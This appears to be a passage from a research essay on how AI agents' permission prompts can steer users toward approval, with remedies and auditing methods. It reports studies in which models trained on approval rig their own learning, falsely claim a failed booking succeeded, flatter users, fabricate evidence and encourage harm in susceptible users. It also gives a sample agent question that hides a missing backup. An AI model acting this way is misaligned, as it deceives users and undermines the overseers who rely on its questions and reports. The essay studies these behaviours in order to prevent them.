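This pressure exists only when approvals feed back into training. An agent that isn't trained on the answers to its permission prompts could still carry over habits from training on other kinds of approval, such as ratings of its replies.

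### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn what people want while already acting on what they have learned so far. Each agent learns a reward function, R, which scores every possible course of events. Its learning process is the rule that assigns a probability to each candidate R based on the agent's history, h, of actions and observations. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions.

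A learning process is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function that the agent can expect to learn. In symbols, the sum

Σ P(h | π) · e(h)

over all complete histories has to be the same for every π, where e(h) is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. This must hold from every point in the agent's history, not only at the start.

A process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment, μ. The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

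P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum is over all possible environments.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can change the goal to having its opponent win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% whether or not it makes the change, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will change the goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

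### Choosing between two supervisors

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent which career to follow and treats the answer as final. An office agent could do much the same. Suppose it must find out whether its company wants some old customer records deleted, and it can ask either of two supervisors. The lenient one approves 90% of such requests and the strict one approves 20%. The agent treats either supervisor's answer as final. It scores 10 points for deleting the records if it has learned that the company wants this, 1 point for keeping them if it has learned the opposite, and nothing otherwise.

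The agent can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 points if it asks the lenient supervisor and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 if it asks the strict one. The process is riggable because the agent can raise its chance of learning "delete" from 20% to 90% by choosing whom to ask. It would give up as many as 6.3 points to reach the lenient supervisor, even though doing so wastes those points whatever the company wants.

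The agent may also expect a higher score if it doesn't ask at all. Suppose only the strict supervisor is available and the agent starts out 50% sure that the company wants the records deleted. Deleting them without asking is worth an expected 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, compared with 2.8 for asking. Armstrong and colleagues saw this in a simulation where both parents would have recommended medicine, which was worth fewer points than banking. The agent avoided both parents and went for the banker's money. It expected 4.9 points but got −0.1 when scored by the goal it would have learned from asking.

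The remedy in this case is for the agent to treat an answer as evidence, not as a final ruling. Suppose the company's written policy, which the agent can't see, is equally likely to allow or forbid the deletion. The agent knows how often each supervisor approves in each case and uses Bayes' rule to weigh the answer it gets. These figures are also invented.

| | Lenient supervisor | Strict supervisor |
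|---|---|---|
| Approves if the policy allows deletion | 98% | 38% |
| Approves if the policy forbids deletion | 82% | 2% |
| Approves overall | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that deletion is allowed after a "yes" | 54% | 95% |
| Chance that deletion is allowed after a "no" | 10% | 39% |
| Average chance over both answers | 50% | 50% |

The average is 50% whichever supervisor the agent asks, so the agent can no longer bias its conclusion by choosing whom to ask. It now also has a reason to ask the strict supervisor. If an allowed deletion gains 10 points and a forbidden one loses 10, an agent that deletes only after a "yes" gains an average of 1.8 points by asking the strict supervisor and 0.8 by asking the lenient one.

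This works because the written policy gives the agent a fact to learn about, and because someone has measured how each supervisor answers. If the supervisors instead want different things, somebody has to decide whose wishes count before the agent starts asking.

### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent told to pursue whatever goal someone puts in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. If the agent is instead told to pursue the goal that someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own note, because the note is not evidence of what the person would have written.

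More generally, the developer chooses a default policy, π₀, in advance. The agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

The office agent's default could be to ask the strict supervisor one plain question on Monday morning. A "yes" from the lenient supervisor would then count only as evidence of what the strict supervisor would have said.

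In one of the paper's simulations, the default was to ask the mother. An ordinary agent asked the father instead because he stood closer, which saved time. It expected 5.2 points but earned an average of 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual agent made the longer trip to the mother and earned 5.0.

Outside a simulation, nobody observes what a supervisor would have said, so the agent has to predict it from a good model of that person. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, note that the known remedies for tampering with feedback are hard to implement. Some require this kind of counterfactual reasoning or full Bayesian reasoning, and others limit people's ability to correct the agent.

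The choice of default also matters, because an uninfluenceable process can still be wrong. The simulation assumed that the mother was right. If the default question is misleading, the agent will still pursue the answer to it.

The most serious limit of this remedy is that people change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues accept that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Suppose that on Monday the strict supervisor would have let the agent delete the records, but on Tuesday the supervisor learns that a court needs them. An agent committed to Monday's hypothetical answer would delete them anyway. The remedy therefore suits learning about general preferences better than getting permission, because a refusal should stop the agent whatever the supervisor would have said the day before.

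In a cruder version that is easier to build, ordinary software instead of the model chooses the respondent and fills in a fixed template. The agent could still affect the answer through the facts it supplies for the template.

### Early experiments on training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models for human approval makes their wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose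 from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tend to write.

This result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the stories short. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from the part it was given. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They don't dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

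In a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original researchers say that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that withholding the story imitates reviewers who have no time to read it. The second point partly holds here, because people who answer permission prompts often can't see the facts either. But an agent usually can see them, while this model mostly couldn't and so had little to improve except its persuasiveness. The experiment is better evidence about approval from uninformed judges than about RLHF in general.

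*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

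It also learned to use questions, sometimes trying to put the user off ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?") and sometimes acting as if the attempt had never happened and asking for more information. Both would look like ordinary clarifying questions to the user. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped but the attempts to put users off increased.

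The model could also adapt to individual users. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward this, even when they made up 2% of all users, and to behave well with everyone else. An average over all users would therefore hardly have shown the problem.

In a later test, the researchers had one of these models write out its reasoning, which almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This fits the idea that a model can steer people's answers without planning to harm them, although written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the tasks so that bad behaviour could earn high ratings.

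### Results since 2025

A similar problem affected real users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it within days. The update included several other changes, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

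In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to truthfulness. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. In a simulated shop, an assistant had information about each product that the customer couldn't see. The table shows how often one model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

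| What the assistant knew | Before training for satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When asked separately about its beliefs, the model still seemed able to judge what was true, but its claims depended less on those beliefs. Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, became 57.8% more frequent in the shop. It also did the most harm to customers' choices after training, nearly twice as much as before. These were small, older models, and another model classified most of the statements, though it agreed reasonably well with human judges.

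In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, using a fixed list of evidence. The models received more reward the further they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. When the juror began with 10% confidence in the defendant's guilt, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Models trained against a neutral juror also invented evidence, but in fewer trials. If real agents behave similarly, training against cautious reviewers could produce more fabrication than training against less cautious ones.

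Logical arguments also tended to go with larger changes in belief, so fabrication wasn't the only tactic that worked. The reward didn't distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones. The models became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on, so some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than lies.

Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Teaching a model to spot fabrications did not reliably help by itself. The same model played the juror and identified the dishonest tactics, so any blind spots would affect both roles.

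### Whether anyone has measured the questions

Most of these experiments measured answers, arguments or claims. Williams and colleagues came closest to measuring questions when they counted how often the model tried to talk users out of booking. But that count combined questions with statements and came from one task.

Other researchers have measured questions directly, but without rewarding approval. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction (2026)* rewards an assistant for how much of a simulated user's intent it recovers before the user runs out of patience. *InfoPO (2026)* rewards questions for the information they provide, and checks whether the agent exploits this by asking vague questions that draw long replies. *InterviewPlayground (2026)* counts leading questions by AI interviewers.

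*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data (2026)* compares two rewards for an agent that asks about ambiguous requests for data. One scores the agent's questions, giving nothing for a question when the request was already clear. The other scores only whether the final result is correct. The researchers also checked whether the simulated user gave the answer away. This leakage was higher with the reward for correct results in nine of ten comparisons, which could mean the agent had learned to draw out more than it should. However, only one difference was statistically clear, and the comparison the researchers had planned in advance showed no effect.

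The argument that rewarding approval would distort an agent's permission prompts therefore rests mainly on how such rewards affect other kinds of output. A direct test would train an agent on approvals and compare its questions about the same actions before and after training.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Steering isn't always wrong, since an agent may have good reasons to argue for an action. Philosophers disagree about when influence becomes manipulation, and Kenton and colleagues review three main accounts. On the first, which they trace to Joseph Raz, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity for rational deliberation. But graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may do this too, and many people wouldn't call them manipulative. On the second, which Robert Noggle has defended, manipulation is trickery that gives someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This leaves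 out charm and emotional blackmail. On the third, manipulation is pressure that makes refusing worse for the person, but this leaves out many tricks.

Kenton and colleagues call an agent's communication manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the agent because the communication bypassed their reasoning, led them into a faulty mental state or put pressure on them. The benefit can simply be a higher reward in training, and the agent need not intend to manipulate.

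This suggests a working line for an agent's questions:

- The agent **informs** if it gives the facts that matter to the decision, whichever answer they favour.
- It **persuades** if it openly argues for one answer, using relevant reasons that the person can check and reject.
- It **manipulates** if it gets a rewarded answer by bypassing the person's reasoning, giving them a faulty belief or emotion, or putting them under pressure.

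Suppose an agent asks, "Deleting this folder will free 40 gigabytes and speed up your laptop. Shall I go ahead?" Both claims are true, but the agent has found that the folder has no backup and doesn't mention it. The user has time to think and faces no pressure, but if they expect the agent to mention serious drawbacks, they will probably conclude that there are none. That belief is faulty, so the question is manipulative if training rewarded approval. Kenton and colleagues would also call it deceptive, because they count withholding information as deception when an agent is supposed to cooperate with the person.

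The verdict on this example depends on whether the agent had the missing fact and whether that fact could reasonably change the answer. If the user already knows that there is no backup, omitting that fact creates no false belief. If the agent never checked for a backup, it has made a mistake, although rewarding approval gives it little reason to check. If it says, "Here is the case for deleting the folder, but I haven't listed the drawbacks," it is persuading openly. That is honest, but it makes a poor safety question.

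The definition is deliberately broad. Kenton and colleagues admit it could cover a joke or a story with a twist, and they don't claim that manipulation is always wrong. For safety questions, this breadth does little harm if it only leads someone to look at the wording again.

### If every question influences its answer

A critic could object that this line can't be drawn, because every question influences its answer. An agent has to name the action, put one option first and choose when to ask, and each choice can change what people say. If no question is neutral, there is nothing to compare a manipulative one with.

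Some influence is unavoidable, so the main concern is why the agent uses a particular wording. Suppose a fixed template raises the approval rate by ten percentage points for every action. The answers are biased, but the agent can't exploit the bias, and developers can measure it and allow for it. If the agent can instead decide case by case whether to use the template, it may do so only when it expects a refusal. The extra approvals then go to the most doubtful actions, and a developer who corrects for the average bias will still overestimate support for those actions.

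The objection still partly holds, because someone has to write the template. A fixed template stops the agent from steering the answers, but the company that built the agent can still steer them. A developer who tries ten versions and keeps the one with the most approvals has done by hand what training did with "tidying".

An agent can also adapt a question without steering the answer. A user who doesn't program needs to read "delete" rather than the name of a shell command. Developers can choose between wordings by testing whether people understand what the action will do, as Hossain and colleagues did with their approval screens. A developer who rewards approval instead would discard a clearer wording if it lowered the approval rate.

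## How to word a safety question

Survey researchers, doctors and police interviewers have long had to ask questions that people can misunderstand or answer carelessly, and developers can use their methods to write permission prompts. Researchers have tried only some of these methods with AI agents, and nobody seems to have tested the seven steps below together.

| Step | Source of the evidence | Tested with agents? | Main cost |
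|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the effect and whether the user can undo it | Approval screens; what practitioners want | Effect: yes, combined with other changes. Undoing: no | Software has to work out the effect |
| 2. Quote the user's own restriction | Approval screens | Only together with a history of events | About 15 seconds, including the history |
| 3. Separate recorded facts from the agent's account | Approval screens | Only in combination | About 7 seconds for the exact details |
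| 4. Describe the options in parallel terms | Framing experiments | No | A few words per option |
| 5. Give both gains and losses | Medical decision aids | No | A few words per option |
| 6. Offer "I cannot tell" and a safe default | Surveys | No | Delays and lost answers |
| 7. Ask an open question before a closed one | Witness interviews; AI survey interviewers | In surveys, but not for permission | About 45 seconds per question |

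### Facts the prompt should contain

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, and their results give a rough estimate of how much time the first three steps add. People took about 7 seconds longer when the screen added the exact details of the tool call, and about 15 seconds more when it also added the user's restriction and a log of earlier events. Each addition lowered the unsafe approval rate by 11 or 12 percentage points.

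People found the fuller screens more demanding. On a 100-point workload scale, they rated the conventional prompt 27.3 and the ledger 43.0. But their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.210 with the conventional prompt and 0.143 with the ledger, where zero is perfect.

The experiment introduced the restriction and the log together, so it can't show how much the restriction alone helped. But quoting "summary totals only" takes almost no effort, so it is still worth doing. The agent should use the user's exact words, because people often don't notice when someone misreports their earlier choices.

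For the third step, developers can follow the ledger and keep the agent's description separate from the facts. An agent that has followed planted instructions might describe a file of raw invoices as "the totals". Ordinary software should therefore fill in the file names, recipients and backup status, and the agent's explanation should appear under its own label.

The evidence for telling people whether they can undo an action is weaker. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners care about this and about being able to work out afterwards what happened. That shows that people want the information, but not that it improves their decisions. A reassuring line could make them careless, so a prompt should offer an undo only if the software has checked that it will work.

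### Describing the options

Parallel wording means giving the same information about every option, in the same order. If one button is labeled "Free up 6 GB" and the other "Leave the task unfinished", the user sees a gain on one side and a loss on the other. A better prompt lists, for both options, the space freed and the files lost. The framing experiments suggest that this should remove one source of bias, but they didn't test it on agents' prompts.

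Medicine offers the best evidence for listing gains and losses together. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or web pages that describe a patient's options, with the benefits and harms of each, and help the patient work out what matters to them. The 2024 update of the Cochrane review of these aids, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than people who received usual care. They were also 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately and 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. They didn't regret their decisions any less. Using an aid during an appointment lengthened it by about 1.5 minutes.

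A permission prompt probably won't have effects this large. Patients may spend a long time with an aid and have a strong reason to pay attention, while a developer may answer a prompt in seconds. The trials also tested whole aids, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from listing gains beside losses.

### Letting people say they cannot tell

Fewer people invent opinions about imaginary laws when a question includes a "no opinion" option, which is a good reason to offer one. The best-known evidence against offering it comes from nine experiments that Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002. People with less education, people who put in less effort, and people near the end of a survey chose "no opinion" more often. The remaining answers were no more reliable than when the option was missing. Krosnick calls it satisficing when people settle for an acceptable answer to avoid the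 work of finding a good one. On this view, the option loses real opinions because some people who have them choose "no opinion" to save effort.

This objection is serious for a pollster but weaker for an agent that asks permission. A pollster needs to know what everyone thinks, but the agent's question is meant to prevent harm, and a user who picks "I cannot tell" to save effort might otherwise have picked "Yes". When a user picks that option, the agent should hold the action and show something useful, such as a list of the files. Krosnick's findings still matter if developers plan to learn from the answers, because a user who picks "I cannot tell" may still have a preference.

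### Open questions before closed ones

Investigators who interview children about suspected abuse have to avoid suggesting answers. The NICHD protocol, named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, sets out how to do this. The interviewer first explains that the child can say "I don't know" and should correct any mistakes the interviewer makes. The interviewer then uses open invitations, such as "Tell me everything that happened", and asks the child to say more about things the child has mentioned. The interviewer asks questions that offer a choice of answers only late in the interview, and only if essential details are missing.

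A 2007 review by Michael Lamb and colleagues found that interviewers using the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions, and about half as many questions that offered options or suggested an answer. This shows that a script can change how people ask questions. It is less direct evidence that the answers are more accurate, because in a real investigation usually nobody knows exactly what happened. Children recalling abuse are also in a very different position from adults deciding what to do with their files.

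*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is closer to an agent's situation. A chatbot built on GPT-3, an early language model, surveyed about 1,800 Americans on national issues, the economy, news sources and jobs. One group got no follow-up questions. In the second group, the chatbot assigned each answer to a category and asked the person to confirm it. In the third, it usually asked people to say more.

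Asking people to say more produced more specific answers, with more reasons, on the two opinion topics. The average chat took six minutes instead of three, which is at least about 45 extra seconds for each of up to four follow-ups. People rated the experience slightly worse. The effect on dropouts is unclear, because the paper's raw counts and its statistical analysis differ on which group had more. The chatbot followed up on at least 96% of answers on every topic, so the experiment doesn't show that it could identify which answers needed more detail.

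The problem with the requests for confirmation was instead that people nearly always said yes. The table compares their answers with the judgement of human coders, who read a sample of 100 responses on each topic.

| Topic | Categories that respondents confirmed | Categories that coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 95.9% | 79.7% |
| View of the economy | 96.2% | 90.9% |
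| Reason for that view | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Preferred news source | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% |

If the coders were right about the news sources, 39.1% of the chatbot's categories were wrong, but respondents rejected only 7%, so they must have confirmed at least four in five of the wrong ones. Some of the gap may exist because people know what they meant better than a coder does. But respondents also chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards agreeing. It also suggests that people may not use an "I cannot tell" button when they should.

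To find out what matters to a user, an agent should ask "What do you need to keep?" before it asks "You only need the photos, right?" The open question takes 45 seconds, which is justified at the start of a large clean-up but not before every deletion.

### Rewriting a poor prompt

Suppose a user asks an agent to install an accounting program and adds, "Don't delete anything I need for my taxes." The laptop runs out of space, and the agent asks:

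> Clean up old files to finish the task? Yes / No

The prompt takes less than three seconds to read. (The reading times here assume 238 words per minute, the average for silent reading of English non-fiction in a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert.) But "clean up" hides a deletion, "old" could mean anything, and "to finish the task" mentions only the benefit and implies that there is no other way. The first change is to state the effect and whether the user can undo it:

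> Permanently delete 212 files in Downloads that nobody has opened for a year? There is no backup. Yes / No

This takes about 5 seconds to read. The user now knows what they would lose, but may have forgotten what else is in the folder. The second change adds their restriction and a recorded fact that bears on it:

> You told me: "Don't delete anything I need for my taxes." Of the 212 files, 14 have "invoice" or "receipt" in their names.

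The prompt now takes about 11 seconds. It still offers only deletion or nothing, so the third change replaces "Yes" and "No" with parallel options that each give a gain and a loss. That brings it to 22 seconds. The last change adds "I can't tell" and a safe default, for a total of 102 words and about 26 seconds:

An agent could word a safety question like this: "The accounting program needs 4 GB more space. What should I do with 212 files in Downloads that nobody has opened for a year? There is no backup. You told me, 'Don't delete anything I need for my taxes,' and 14 of the files have 'invoice' or 'receipt' in their names. I can delete all 212, which frees 6 GB, but you cannot get them back. I can move them to your external drive, which also frees 6 GB, and you can move them back. I can keep them here, which frees no space, and you can still delete them later. If you can't tell, I can show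 you the files. I'll leave everything in place until you answer."

The agent doesn't need an open question here, because the user has already said what matters. If the user hadn't mentioned taxes, the agent could have asked "What do you need to keep in Downloads?" before searching for files to remove.

A prompt this long would be unbearable if it appeared often. Reading 100 of them would take about 43 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for the original, and many people would stop reading. But writing it out also shows that the agent was proposing the wrong action. Moving the files frees enough space and is easy to reverse, and the agent can leave out the 14 doubtful files without asking. The question then becomes much shorter:

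> Move 198 files from Downloads to your external drive to free 5 GB? You can move them back. I'll leave out 14 files that may be for your taxes. Yes / No / Show me the files

This version takes about 9 seconds to read. Some tax records may have unhelpful names, so the user still needs a way to see the list, but a mistake would no longer destroy anything. The long version is worth reading only when the agent has no reversible alternative.

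### Whether the agent should recommend an answer

An agent could give its own recommendation before the user answers, afterwards, or not at all. The main reason to give it is that the agent may know more than the user, but the main risk is that the user then looks only for evidence that supports it.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found support for both concerns. In its first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then discussed each question with a model they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's original answers.

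In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw a model's answer to each of 48 questions, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. The model was again right 75% of the time. Checking made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The same thing happened in a later group that could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that when people found support for any part of the model's argument, they became more confident in its conclusion. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were about as accurate as everyone else, but the group was very small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random.

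Everyone in the main experiments recorded a guess before seeing the model's answer, so committing to a view first doesn't reliably protect people from this bias. The researchers didn't vary when the recommendation appeared, so the experiments can't show whether it does less harm if it comes later.

The researchers tested showing both sides by having half of the people in the first experiment read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before the discussion. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The result is still encouraging for permission prompts, because a reviewer prevents harm only when the agent is wrong.

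When an agent asks permission for an action, the user can guess that it favours going ahead. Adding "I recommend approving this" gives the user no new facts and may increase the pressure to agree. It would probably be better to include the strongest reason against the action, such as the missing backup. If the agent thinks the action is a mistake, it should say so before the user answers, or not propose the action.

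A recommendation is more useful when the user is choosing between technical options, such as two ways of storing a password. The agent could let the user answer first, then object only if it has a reason that the user can check. This interrupts the user a second time only when they disagree. On matters of taste, the agent should recommend something only if the user asks. This division is a judgement based on experiments with quiz questions, and nobody seems to have tested it with agents.

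### Whether a safe default is a nudge

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, define a nudge as a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without removing options or significantly changing their incentives. A safe default fits this definition if it changes people's answers. One could therefore object that a developer who condemns steering people towards "Yes" should not steer them towards "No" either.

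The objection applies more strongly to a preselected "No" button than to a rule that the agent waits if nobody answers. Preselection can change the answers of people who are present and able to choose, and it is easy to avoid by leaving every button unselected. When nobody answers, however, the agent must either wait or go ahead, and going ahead would treat silence as consent. Waiting may still influence the outcome, but an agent that needs permission doesn't have it until someone says yes.

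Waiting for a reply isn't always safe. A bill may be due at midnight, or the agent may be halfway through moving a database. When waiting could cause harm, the agent should ask in advance what to do if the user doesn't reply, prefer a default that the user can reverse, and state that default in the prompt. If the user never replies, the agent should record that it got no answer, not that the user preferred the default.

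### Developers' rules on asking

OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) covers parts of this procedure. Before asking, a model should try to find the answer in the context or a trusted source. It can replace a trivial question with a stated assumption that the user can correct. The model should say when it will take an action that is logically necessary for the request, but it needn't wait for approval. It should ask before taking an action that goes beyond what the request clearly implies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly calls for agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

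The Model Spec says that when a model asks someone to confirm a sensitive or irreversible action, it should explain what information it will send, who will receive it, and whether the recipient seems trustworthy or the request seems unusual. These details suit an email better than a deletion, which has no recipient. The rule is a guideline, the Model Spec's weakest level of instruction, so developers and users can override it implicitly.

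OpenAI's rules on an agent's scope have the highest level of authority, and nobody can override them in a conversation. The agent and user must agree on what the agent may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI warns that too narrow a scope could get users into the habit of confirming everything. Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the agent defaults to the safe option of stopping until the user confirms a new scope.

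The Model Spec forbids models from steering users towards their own agenda through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Under a separate honesty rule, models must not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. An agent that knew there was no backup and still asked "Clean up old files to finish the task?" would probably break the honesty rule, but a developer can override it with an explicit instruction.

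OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly concerned teenagers. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. Neither summary mentions a change to the rules on confirming actions, though both updates included smaller edits.

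It is hard to say how well agents follow these rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several OpenAI models on 596 prompts. They found that 72% of GPT-4o's responses complied with the Model Spec, compared with 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts covered text conversations but not agentic settings, which OpenAI tests internally.

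Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement than on fixed rules. Its constitution makes not undermining human oversight Claude's top priority. The January 2026 version limits Claude to legitimate ways of influencing people, such as evidence and sound arguments, and forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This seems to forbid choosing a wording because it makes people more likely to click "Yes".

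Anthropic accepts that clear rules make the most sense when mistakes have serious consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three can apply when an agent asks permission to do something irreversible. That reasoning supports a fixed template for these requests, even if Claude words its other questions freely.

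## How to audit the quality of an agent's questions

A developer who has rewritten an agent's prompts still has to find out whether people make better decisions with them. An audit can test for each kind of failure separately. User complaints are not enough, because users complain only about harm they notice.

| Failure | What the auditor does | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| People miss harmful requests | Places seeded prompts among real ones | Unsafe approval rate and false refusal rate |
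| Answers are unstable | Repeats a request later | Share of repeats that get the same answer |
| Wording changes the answer | Shows equivalent wordings | Difference between the answers |
| Order changes the answer | Shuffles the options | How often each option wins in each position |
| People misunderstand the action | Asks what the action will do | Share of correct answers |
| People are sure of wrong answers | Asks how confident they are | Brier score |
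| Answers ignore the stakes | Changes the amount at risk | Change in the refusal rate |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four diagnostics for annotation data, three of which appear in the table. Repeated items can reveal non-attitudes, equivalent wordings can reveal constructed preferences, and a change of order can reveal satisficing. The fourth diagnostic, comparing annotators across several related items, can reveal people who understand a criterion differently. None of the four requires a right answer, so they suit questions of taste. Permission prompts often have a right answer, so an auditor can also use seeded prompts, comprehension questions and confidence ratings.

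### Repeating, rewording and reordering

To measure response stability, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of the items each person sees. At least 20 other items should separate an item from its repeat, and the repeat should preferably fall in a different session, so that people don't answer from memory. Judging one person's stability takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

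Permission prompts are harder to repeat. If 5% of prompts are repeated, a user would have to answer 400 prompts to see 20 repeats. If the user approved a request the first time, the action has already run, so the auditor has to repeat the request in a test environment or find a very similar one.

The scores also need a different baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues treat agreement of about 50% as a sign of random answers, which is right when both answers are equally common. But someone who approves requests at random with probability a will give the same answer twice with probability

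a² + (1 − a)²

A user who pays no attention and approves 97% of requests at random would give the same answer twice about 94% of the time, which could look like an excellent stability score. Auditors can reduce this problem by repeating requests that people have some reason to refuse.

To test the effect of wording, the auditor needs two versions of a question that contain the same information. For example, an auditor could compare "Delete 50 of the 1,000 records?" with "Keep 950 of the 1,000 records and delete the rest?", but couldn't add "There is no backup" to only one of them. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are also unsuitable, because the second question adds a criterion. Showing each version to different people takes little effort and measures the average effect. To find out which individuals respond to the wording, the auditor has to show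 both versions to the same people, preferably days apart.

Shuffling the options can also show how much their order affects people's answers. If people choose "Move the files" 60% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, its position changes the result by about 15 percentage points. It is safer to try this in a test environment, because a user who always finds "No" on the right may click the wrong button when it moves.

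Ghafouri and colleagues tried the wording test in a small survey. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair made a similar request in different words. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Two of the fifteen participants changed a rating by 15 points or more.

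This demonstrates the method but does not show how common framing effects are. The sample is tiny, and the published figures are hard to reconcile. The reported average and spread imply that one pair shifted by at least 25 points on average, which is unlikely if only two people moved by 15 or more. The paired wordings may also not have been equivalent. One prompt asked how a researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other left out that condition and asked for detailed steps. Before running such a test, an auditor could ask a separate group of people whether the two versions mean the same thing.

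### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. One reviewer refuses 3% of requests at random, including about three of the harmful ones. Another refuses 90 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. Both reviewers approve 97% of all requests, so you can't distinguish them by approval rate.

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, measures a reviewer's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones separately from their willingness to refuse. Both affect how often the reviewer refuses. The theory assumes that each request gives the reviewer some impression of danger, that harmful requests give a stronger impression on average, and that the reviewer refuses when the impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that harmful and harmless requests make. The position of the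 threshold, written c, describes the reviewer's willingness to refuse.

d′ = z(correct refusals) − z(false refusals)

c = −½ × [z(correct refusals) + z(false refusals)]

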